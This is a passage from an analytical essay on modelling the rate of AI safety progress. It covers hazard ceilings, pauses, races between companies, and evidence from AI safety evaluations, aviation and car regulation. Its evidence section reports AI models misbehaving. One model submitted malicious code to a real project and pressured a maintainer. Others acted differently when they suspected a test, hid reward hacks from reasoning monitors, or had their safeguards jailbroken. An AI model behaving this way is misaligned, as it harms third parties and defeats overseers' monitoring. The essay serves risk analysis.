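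Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how fast the company can learn. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To reduce it to the ceiling, the company needs

ln(2.82/0.0492) = 4.05 units of knowledge,

or nearly six halvings of the hazard. With all its compute in safety research, it gains 0.236 units a month, so the minimum learning time is

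4.05/0.236 = 17.2 months.

The company has 30 months, counting the 18-month takeoff period and the 12 months of permitted delay. At Gan's fitted value for research productivity, the minimum learning time is 17.2 months, and it rises in inverse proportion as productivity falls. It reaches 30 months when productivity is 0.57 of the fitted value (17.2/30), and below that no schedule can keep both promises.

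Progress that needs no dedicated compute would take 94 months to produce 4.05 units by itself, far too slow to meet the deadline. The usual 5 percent safety share would cut this to 47 months, and a 25 percent share would cut it to 29, which is barely within the deadline before counting step hazard.

A reader who thinks 75 percent is far too high can assume a lower full-speed risk and still get the 0.57 threshold. Gan gets it with risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, provided that the ceiling falls along with the hazard and the pause removes the same proportion of the hazard. The threshold stays the same because it depends on the ratio between the final hazard and the ceiling, which doesn't change.

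The result is much more sensitive to the judgment about how much the pause lowers risk. Suppose the pause lowers it from 75 percent to 60 percent, instead of to 40 percent as in the AI Futures Project's illustration. Gan does not consider this case. Refitting the model then gives a yield of only 3.6 percent of later hazard a month. With the same ceiling, the minimum learning time becomes 31.5 months. This reverses the conclusion, because the regulator could not keep both promises even if research were exactly as productive as expected.

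### Learning first, then catching up on development

Even with a productivity above 0.57, the company may still be unable to keep both promises, because learning in the minimum time leaves no compute for developing the models. Gan therefore constructs a policy, called learn-then-replay, that leaves some compute for development. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and its models do not improve. It then develops them along the original full-speed path, a year late.

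Growing compute makes this possible. After a year, the company has four times as much, so it can match its original research effort with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. It puts the other 87.5 percent into safety until the takeoff period ends in month 30.

With learn-then-replay, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. This policy requires more knowledge than the minimum calculation suggests, because developing the final model at full speed adds a step hazard as large as the model's state hazard. The company must therefore halve the hazard once more, which brings the total knowledge required to 4.74 units. At a productivity of 0.69, the first year provides 1.96 units and the next 18 months provide 2.78. Gan's results do not settle whether any policy would work at productivities between 0.57 and 0.69.

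Customers bear the cost of the extra safety research. The table compares three versions of the policy.

| Version | Lowest productivity at which it works | Five-year loss of customer services | Chance of catastrophe at fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| Cheapest version at fitted productivity: learn for 7.5 months | 1 | 4.1% | 8% |
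| Learn for 12 months, then 5 percent to safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |

The last version exceeds the ceiling at the fitted productivity. The first version gives the most protection, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. Its five-year loss looks small only because the model assumes that services resume afterwards on a much larger scale. A real company would need another way to pay for its computers during those months, and Gan's model does not include company finances.

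The policy also depends on whether knowledge from early models applies fully to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value by the end of the takeoff period, the first version would need a research productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. A regulator would then need evidence that research productivity was higher than Gan's fitted value before promising both the ceiling and the deadline.

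### Whether to wait for better models

Gan's main scenario favours doing the extra safety research as early as possible. If the company pauses for a month and then resumes the same path, the cumulative hazard it avoids is approximately

m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of operating the current model for that month. At the start of the takeoff period, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Later, the current model is more dangerous and there is less hazard left to avoid. From month 15.9 a pause makes a catastrophe more likely, even though the company continues its usual safety research.

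The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff period, because stronger AI systems could help with safety research. It criticises fixed shares of compute because they add most of the extra time when capability is low. Amodei makes a similar point about the past with his comparison to bacteria. In Gan's model, both views mean that the yield, σ(F), rises with capability.

Gan considers a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability compute to safety. With a constant yield, it is best to pause immediately, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent. Pausing immediately is still best if the yield triples over the takeoff period and nothing else changes, because research done later does not protect the earlier steps.

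Delaying the pause is worthwhile only if early knowledge also loses much of its value. If the yield triples and half the knowledge is lost over the period, the best pause starts in month 9.2 and lowers the probability by 48 points, only three more than an immediate pause. Pausing too late can be worse than pausing too early, because at full speed the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13, and later research can't undo the risk already taken.

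Bostrom's preference for a late pause depends partly on a much larger change in yield. In his scenario with 5 percent progress a year before AGI, the continuous rate of progress rises more than twentyfold when AGI arrives. A modeller choosing between an early and a late pause therefore needs evidence on whether the yield rises and by how much.

### When research yields nothing

Gan sets productivity to almost zero to find out what a slowdown does without safety progress. The 25 percent minimum for safety and the 70 percent minimum for customers were only examples, so Gan adjusts the shares until the takeoff period lasts exactly 30 months. This leaves 7.7 percent of compute for capability research.

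These minimum shares, or compute floors, then *raise* the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The company takes the same capability steps, so step hazard is unchanged, but it operates each dangerous model for longer, which adds state hazard. The other rules have very different effects.

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Compute floors | +5.4 points |
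| AI research only with models from 21 months earlier | +16.8 points |
| More safety compute, all taken from customers | None |
| 12-month pause at the start | −4.7 points |
| 12-month pause from month 15 | +7.7 points |

For these figures, Gan rescales the hazard so that the risk at full speed is still 75 percent. Without rescaling, the risk at full speed would be 99.6 percent if research were useless, and the floors could add only 0.24 points.

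The early pause lowers the risk even though nobody learns anything from it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels of capability. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, and moving through those levels faster removes 0.201. This benefit assumes that step hazard doesn't depend on how quickly the steps follow one another. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, worries that compute left unused during an international agreement could cause a dangerously fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

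The floors lower the risk unless safety research is close to useless. At a quarter of the fitted research productivity, they lower it by 15.3 points, but at 1 percent of the fitted productivity they raise it by 4.6 points.

Compute floors fix the length of the takeoff period but leave the risk uncertain. A hazard ceiling instead limits the monthly hazard, so the delay depends on how productive safety research is. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, Gan's version of the ceiling delays development by 52 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because the company spends so many months near the permitted hazard. Staying at the ceiling for even 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk would do better to cap cumulative hazard.

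### How the cost of safety changes over time

The best time for safety research also depends on what else its resources could be used for. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan measures the services customers lose when compute goes to safety research instead. This loss grows as models improve, because each unit of compute becomes more valuable to customers. Knowledge gained earlier also protects against more of the hazard, since more of it is still ahead. Gan concludes that the company should do more of its safety research early, relative to the compute it gives customers, unless the research yield rises quickly.

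If customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff period, this approach lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. The company could instead take the compute from capability research. This option becomes more attractive when much of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because slower development gives that learning more time and extra safety compute then adds less.

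Models of economic growth tend to support the opposite conclusion about timing. In Aschenbrenner's first draft, society shifts resources towards safety as it gets richer. In Gan's model, by contrast, lost services are valued equally at every date, the danger ends with the takeoff period, and learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. The timescales also differ greatly. A society that expects to grow richer over centuries has far more reason to postpone spending than a company with 18 months left.

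Donors face a similar choice, but their money earns interest while they wait. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) concluded that donors as a group should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that donors were spending no more than 3 percent. The best schedule was usually 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the interest, so in their model spending only the interest is usually a significant mistake but not a disastrous one.

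In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a donor spends money to build up two stocks, safety research and influence over how companies develop AI. Both have diminishing returns. The model also allows for a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI arrives, which reveals the arrival date and prompts the donor to spend all the remaining money. The possibility of an alarm is a reason to keep money in reserve, but diminishing returns limit what donors can achieve by spending it all at the end. Gan's formula suggests how strong that limit could be, since twenty times the compute increases learning only 2.7 times.

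Long time steps in a model can hide this problem. The forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models donors who choose their spending once a decade for two centuries, because yearly choices would be too hard to compute. Such a model can compare broad strategies, but it cannot show whether donors could respond during a takeoff lasting 18 months.

### Races between companies

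The analysis so far has assumed a single company that follows whatever rule the regulator chooses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead models three competing companies that choose how much compute to put into capability research. They get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

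The 18 months are an input rather than a prediction, because Gan adjusts how strongly the companies respond to the prospect of winning until they put an assumed 50 percent of their compute into capability research. The 69 months come from the model but depend heavily on the assumed safety progress. Every company keeps its safety share at 5 percent, so safety knowledge grows only with time. The racing companies finish with 1.6 units of it, compared with 5.9 for the companies under the common rule. The large benefit of cooperation therefore comes mainly from assuming that safety improves with time, even though Gan built the model around research effort.

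The same assumptions make time look more valuable than effort. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent but kept racing, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. The drop is limited partly by diminishing returns, which mean that a fivefold increase in the safety share makes learning only 1.6 times as fast. If returns diminished less, minimum safety shares would compare better with limits on speed.

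In Gan's model, companies race because each wants the commercial prize for finishing first and each takes account of only part of the danger its own speed creates. Removing the prize first eliminates more than nine tenths of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but the prize's share depends on which cause Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, it is 65 percent. One company that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule does, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

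Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, it could reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but it would not slow the race.

A race can also reduce safety effort, an effect Gan leaves out by holding the safety share fixed. Gan cites a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful. In a more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms may race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. If the safety share falls as competition increases,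 a model that holds it fixed will underestimate the danger of a race.

Competition between countries limits how long a pause can last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a joint pause in which either side might secretly resume development. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so cheating gets faster. A country that starts six months behind the frozen frontier would need 12 months to reach it if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began cheating two years later. The other side's time to respond keeps shrinking, and the cost of the monitoring needed to prevent cheating eventually exceeds what one of the countries gains from the agreement.

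In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both countries extends the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause. If all compute went to safety, even 18.9 months would be just long enough for the 17.2 months of research that Gan's hazard ceiling requires. But if research were a tenth less productive than Gan assumes, it would take 19.1 months, and the agreement would break down before the research was finished.

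## Choosing a range for the rate of progress

Gan's yield of 8.3 percent a month and Bostrom's yearly rates are judgements, because nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard of an AI catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the size of the hazard, and even weaker evidence about whether it is rising or falling. If the hazard had been 10 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, there would still have been a 67 percent chance of no catastrophe in the next four years.

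Researchers do measure things that may be related to the hazard, such as how long a model's safeguards withstand attack or how often the model misbehaves in a test. To get a rate of safety progress from such a measurement, a modeller needs a second number, which could be called the pass-through. If a measured fault shrinks at a continuous rate m, then

s = ε × m,

where s is safety progress as in the no-progress baseline, and ε is the percentage fall in hazard that goes with each 1 percent fall in the fault. At an ε of 1 the hazard falls in step with the fault, and at 0 the improvement has no effect on catastrophe. ε is negative if whatever improved the score also made the danger worse. Researchers can measure m, but so far ε is a matter of judgement. The modeller also has to ask whether the fault would have shrunk if nobody had worked on it.

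### How long safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has published one of the few measurements of safety over time. Its experts look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of malicious request it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to break the other's.

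The effect on the hazard depends almost entirely on the pass-through.

| Pass-through (ε) | Fall in hazard from a 40-fold increase in attack time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0 | None |

There are good reasons to expect a low value. Seven hours may deter a casual user, but a determined group can spend weeks. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and an attacker who has one gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Jailbreaks also concern misuse by people, so in a model of lost control over AI, such as Gan's, the pass-through from this measure could be close to zero even if it were high for bioterrorism.

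The comparison also covers only two systems. The attack that worked on the weaker one was already public, and a different pair would have given a different rate. UK AISI found that basic jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, and that progress was much more limited outside biological misuse. Models whose weights anyone can download are especially hard to protect, because users can easily remove their refusal training. At the time, such models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so strong safeguards on a closed model could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months but not prevent it.

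Companies made this progress by adding safety training and real-time monitoring, and by putting more work into finding and fixing jailbreaks. AISI also used data from a public competition to check whether more capable models resist attack better. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources companies put into them. The 40-fold improvement is therefore not evidence that safety improves on its own, and AISI warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

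### Fewer attacks or better recognition of tests

Measuring what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it would come closer to the danger in Gan's model. AISI had an unplanned opportunity to do this in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was supposed to be attacking a simulated computer network, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had given it internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off.

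Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. In each scenario, they gave a model a cybersecurity challenge, a target it was allowed to attack, and a summary of failed attempts so far. They counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge.

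| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Anthropic Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Anthropic Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
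| Anthropic Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

A modeller who looked only at Anthropic's models from Mythos 5 onwards would conclude that safety was improving extremely fast, but the OpenAI models would suggest the opposite.

Neither trend is a reliable guide to the hazard. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. If a model suspects a test in 90 percent of runs and never attacks in those runs, a measured attack rate of 1 percent means that it attacks in 10 percent of the runs where it suspects nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot be confident that attacks fell because of better alignment rather than greater awareness of being tested.

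The bias can also be in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case it would attack less than 32 percent of the time on the real internet.

GPT-5.5's score of zero is not reassuring either, because the model mostly held back when it met or expected practical obstacles. A more capable successor might get past them even if it were no less aligned. In the baseline equation, the rise across OpenAI's models may reflect growing capability, c, as well as any change in s. A falling attack rate would be better evidence of progress if the models had become more able but less willing to attack.

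The estimated rate of progress also depends on what is measured. In a second experiment, the AISI team replayed the July incident and edited the model's summary of its own work to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked, that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But it went on attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. An evaluator who relied on questions would have recorded better judgement when the behaviour had not changed. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

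### A penalty that hid the problem

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, describes what happened in a small training run when a penalty for "reward hacks" (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) also reached the written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

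Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in hacking-related words.

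Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a 61 percent improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If those features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 = 4.1). In this case ε is negative. The result comes from one small run, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it is a concrete reason to include negative values of ε.

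Other developers have had related problems. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that accidental training of this kind can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional or hide it, and that later models might partly inherit the habit. TNW (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. Such a decline would count as negative progress if monitoring is one of the main defences against a catastrophe.

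Google says it avoids training models directly against its monitors, so that the monitors keep working, but its results for Gemini 4 Argon are mixed. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety report, the blogger thezvi notes that the rate of invented facts fell by more than two thirds from an earlier Gemini model, while awareness of being evaluated rose sharply. Google also could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching several thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The trend in everyday faults is therefore a poor guide to the trend in catastrophic risk.

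### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also improve simply because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by giving each model a capability score, calculated from its results on a dozen benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. It then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on common safety benchmarks.

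Researchers often treated two chat benchmarks as measures of alignment: MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversation, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Among the chat models studied, the correlation with capability was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena. These figures are similar to the average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves, which was 67.5 percent.

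A modeller who estimated c from capability benchmarks and s from a score like MT-Bench would count one improvement twice, as a source of danger and as protection against it. The two might roughly cancel, and the model would show a stable hazard only because of the double counting. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

Later benchmarks measure behaviour more directly, and most show a much weaker connection between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the least safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of -0.45 between capability and misalignment scores in 21 models, which shrank to -0.16 when the panel grew to 40. Among the 19 added models, it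 was +0.07. Differences between developers were much clearer, accounting for roughly a third to a little over half of the variation in safety ranks after adjusting for capability.

Comparisons between models from the same developer also show capability improving more than harm scores. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but made the harm score slightly worse. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the capability score by 0.61 points and improved the harm score by only 0.11.

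Some evidence is more positive. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long computer tasks, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer, especially among proprietary models. The paper suggests safety training as one likely reason, so the better results may partly reflect deliberate safety work. The results also exclude runs in which the model failed to carry out the task.

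All these studies compare models, and none tracks the hazard over time. They still bear on the assumption that safety improves as a by-product of capability. If that effect were strong, more capable models should usually be safer, whoever made them. The differences between developers suggest instead that safety depends a good deal on what each company chooses to do.

### Half a century of airline safety

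AI's record is too short to show whether steady progress can last for decades, so modellers often turn to older technologies. Commercial aviation is the most encouraging case. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk that a passenger who boards a flight will die in an accident or attack. The last column below shows how fast that risk fell, calculated from the midpoints of their periods.

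| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Yearly fall in risk since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 7% |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 5% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 7% |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 10% |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 7% |

The risk fell 39-fold in less than fifty years, or about 7 percent a year on average. This record has no pass-through problem, because Barnett and Reig Torra counted deaths directly. It also shows that progress need not slow once engineers fix the easiest faults.

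But these are risks per boarding, not per year. Passenger numbers grew roughly tenfold between the early 1970s and 2019, so expected deaths per year fell by a factor of only about four. An AI modeller who uses the 7 percent rate has to account for growth in the use of AI separately. The trend also leaves out a danger that appeared late in the period. Barnett and Reig Torra estimated that Covid-19 transmission on aircraft led to at least 4,760 deaths between March 2020 and December 2022.

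Government action also contributed to the 7 percent. After an airliner flew into a Virginia mountainside in 1974, American regulators made airlines install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. After a mid-air collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required collision-avoidance systems. Governments also certify aircraft, license pilots and investigate crashes. Differences between countries suggest how much these institutions matter. In 2018–2022 the risk per boarding was more than thirty times as high in the least safe group of countries as in the safest, although airlines around the world buy many of the same aircraft. Wealth, airports and terrain differ too, so regulation does not explain the whole gap.

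A trend that regulation helped to produce can be used as a forecast only if regulators keep doing similar work. Suppose an industry's risk falls by 7 percent a year, with 4 points coming from rules and inspections and 3 from manufacturers' own improvements. A modeller who uses 7 percent for the case without regulation, and then adds regulation as a policy, will find that the policy adds little. Pielke and colleagues found the same error in the climate scenarios. The aviation record gives only the total, so a modeller has to estimate the manufacturers' share some other way.

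### Car safety rules and the choice of trend

Economists have argued for decades about how to separate the effect of regulation from an existing trend in car safety. From the mid-1960s, the US government required new cars to have safety features such as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and better brakes. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without them. Sam Peltzman challenged this estimate in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975).

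Using data from 1947 to 1965, Peltzman estimated how the death rate depended on income, alcohol, driving speed, the share of young drivers, a trend over time and other factors. He then used these estimates to project death rates for the years after the rules took effect. Actual deaths were no lower than projected, so he concluded that the rules had not reduced them. His explanation was that some of the safety would have come without regulation, because buyers wanted it, and that drivers who felt safer took more risks. In the data, fewer people in cars and more pedestrians appeared to have died.

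A much simpler calculation than Peltzman's shows how much depends on the trend. In US government figures, deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 8.8 in 1947 to about 5.1 in 1960, then rose slightly to 5.3 by 1965 and fell to 4.3 by 1972.

| What would have happened without the rules | Projected rate for 1972 | Apparent effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The average fall of 1947–1965 continues | 4.3 | None |
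| The rate stays at its 1965 level | 5.3 | 18% fewer deaths |
| The slow rise of 1960–1965 continues | 5.7 | 23% fewer deaths |

The number of deaths is the same in every row, so the apparent effect of the rules comes entirely from the assumption about what would have happened without them. Even the old trend partly reflected government action, since states had been building better roads and licensing drivers for decades.

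Critics questioned both Peltzman's model and his data. John Graham and Steven Garber's *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1984) showed that, with modest changes to its form, his equation implied that the rules saved lives. Leon Robertson's *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) compared cars built before and after the standards while both were on the road, rather than projecting a trend. It estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. Robertson's design is stronger for this question, although older cars also differ from newer ones in wear and in who drives them.

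Peltzman's point about behaviour has held up less well than his warning about trends. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), found that seat belt use reduced deaths overall and found no significant sign that belted drivers took more risks. But the reduction was smaller than earlier estimates had suggested. AI companies could create the kind of offset Peltzman described if they respond to better safeguards by giving models more access or more dangerous work. A modeller who uses a laboratory measurement of a safeguard without adjusting it is assuming that companies won't do this.

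AI researchers could copy Robertson's approach by comparing models with and without a particular safeguard over the same period and in the same kinds of work. The comparison would still measure ordinary failures, but it would separate the safeguard's effect from other changes.

### When the first accident is final

Aviation and road safety improved partly because investigators had many accidents to study. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody to learn from it, so AI developers would have to learn from smaller failures, as Shah hoped they would.

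A simple model, which none of the sources above uses, shows what this requires. Suppose that there are on average 100 warnings for every catastrophe, and that each warning lets developers lower the rates of both warnings and catastrophes by 2 percent. Halving the hazard takes 34 warnings, and the chance that all 34 come before a catastrophe is (100/101)^34, or 71 percent. Reaching Gan's hazard ceiling takes nearly six halvings, or about 200 warnings, and the chance of getting that many before a catastrophe is 13 percent.

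As the hazard falls, warnings become rarer at the same rate as catastrophes, so the next event always has a 1 in 101 chance of being the catastrophe. Learning from warnings therefore postpones a catastrophe in this model but never prevents it, however many warnings there are for each catastrophe. To do better, developers have to learn without waiting for failures, or find fixes that reduce catastrophes more than they reduce warnings. A way to shut down a misbehaving system would be one such fix, because the system could still misbehave and alert people while doing less damage.

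Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every danger first appears in a smaller form that people notice.

### A range that includes zero and negative progress

None of this evidence supports a single rate, so a modeller needs a range that fits the scenario being modelled. If nobody deliberately works on safety, the rate includes only safety gains that are by-products of capability work and commercial improvement. The link between capability and safety is weak and inconsistent, so it gives no reason to centre that range above zero. If safety work continues, the range can extend much higher, because the AISI data show that effort can produce large improvements in at least some safeguards.

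Negative progress means that safeguards become less effective for a model of a given capability. It excludes any rise in the hazard caused by models becoming more capable, which c already covers. Negative progress could happen if models learn to recognise tests, if training teaches them to hide their reasoning, or if competition leads companies to drop costly checks.

The table applies some possible rates of progress to the invented example used for the no-progress baseline. In that example, the hazard starts at 0.2 percent a year, and growing capabilities raise it by 5 percent a year.

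| Safety progress (s) | Why a modeller might include it | Chance of catastrophe in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| -7% a year for ten years, then zero | Safeguards lose half their effect in a decade | 59% |
| Zero | Better scores do not lower catastrophic risk | 36% |
| 3.5% a year | Half as fast as aviation | 14% |
| 7% a year | As fast as aviation | 6% |
| 20% a year | Much faster than aviation | 1% |

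The bottom of this range rests on a judgement that AI safety could worsen for ten years as fast as aviation safety has improved, and then stop getting worse. A rate of -7 percent for all fifty years would make a catastrophe almost certain, but people would have to watch their safeguards decay for half a century without responding.

The top of the range also needs a check against experience. Progress of 20 percent a year for fifty years would reduce the hazard from a model of given capability by a factor of about 22,000, whereas airline deaths per boarding fell by a factor of 39 over nearly the same length of time. Even at the 8 percent in the original example, AI safety would have to improve slightly faster than aviation safety did, for half a century, without as many accidents to learn from. A modeller can still defend a higher rate for a few years, since AI safety is a young field and AI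 systems may do much of the research.

A range suited to fifty years does not suit Gan's 18-month takeoff period. At aviation's rate of progress, the hazard would fall by only about 11 percent in 18 months, and the improvement that Gan's ceiling requires would take more than fifty years. For a short period, it is clearer to state the range as the number of times the hazard might halve before the period ends. The range should run from a negative number, meaning that the hazard at a given capability rises, to the six or so halvings that Gan's regulator needs. No historical trend is fast enough to support the upper end, so the argument for it has to rest on what researchers could do in those 18 months.

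New measurements could justify raising the bottom of the range. The most useful would track the same kind of misbehaviour across several generations of models, in settings the models cannot tell from real use, with measures that developers have kept out of training. They would include companies that spend little on safety as well as those that spend a lot. If misbehaviour fell at all of these companies while the models became more able to cause harm, an assumption of negative progress would be much harder to defend. If it fell only at the companies that spent the most, that would be evidence that progress depends on effort, and the range for a world without that effort should still include zero.

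## Designing the sensitivity analysis

A range for the rate of safety progress is of little use until a modeller knows whether any value in it would change the recommendation. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. Modellers often confuse the two. A model built to guide policy also needs a test of whether each input can change the recommendation, because an input can have a large effect on the predicted risk without affecting which option is safer.

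### Testing a decision

The modeller should first name the decision the model is meant to inform, then vary the rate of safety progress, and then vary the form of the equation that produces that rate. After deciding what to hold fixed, they can look for the value at which the recommendation changes and report that value.

In the invented example from the no-progress baseline, the hazard starts at 0.2 percent a year and growing capabilities raise it by 5 percent a year. A government is considering slowing capability growth so that it raises the hazard by only 2 percent a year. If safety progress depends only on calendar time, slowing down lowers the risk at every rate of progress, positive or negative. A modeller who varied only that rate would therefore call the recommendation to slow down robust.

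If safety progress is a by-product of capability work and slows in the same proportion, it falls from 8 percent a year to 3.2 percent. The table gives the chance of catastrophe over 50 years.

| Safety progress before any slowdown | No slowdown | Slowdown, safety follows the calendar | Slowdown, safety follows capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 15.8% | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| 8% a year | 5.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% |

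In the bottom right cell, slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely. The truth may lie between the two forms, with capability work supplying only part of the 8 percent annual improvement in safety. The slowdown then removes three fifths of that part and three fifths of the 5 percent growth in danger. These effects cancel when capability work supplies 5 of the 8 points, so the recommendation flips at a share of five eighths. If safety improves by less than 5 percent a year, no share is large enough to flip it.

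Today's hazard and the length of the forecast don't affect this flip value, although both strongly affect the risk. A better estimate of today's hazard would therefore not help the government choose, but evidence about where safety progress comes from would. This holds only because the example ignores the benefits of faster AI development. If the government weighed them against the risk, the size of the risk would matter.

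### What one-at-a-time runs miss

Many modellers change one input at a time, returning each to its original value before changing the next. In the example, a modeller might start by assuming that safety improves by 3 percent a year and that this progress depends on calendar time. Slowing down remains the safer option if the modeller raises the rate to 8 percent, or keeps it at 3 percent and makes progress depend on capability instead. The recommendation reverses only when both assumptions change together, and a modeller who changes one at a time never tests that combination.

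Two inputs interact when the effect of changing them together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to explain why one-at-a-time runs tend to miss interactions. The possible combinations of three inputs, each with its own range, form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the runs therefore lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25 percent of the space. An earlier paper, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, presented this kind of proof, which was intended to settle the argument against one-at-a-time analysis.

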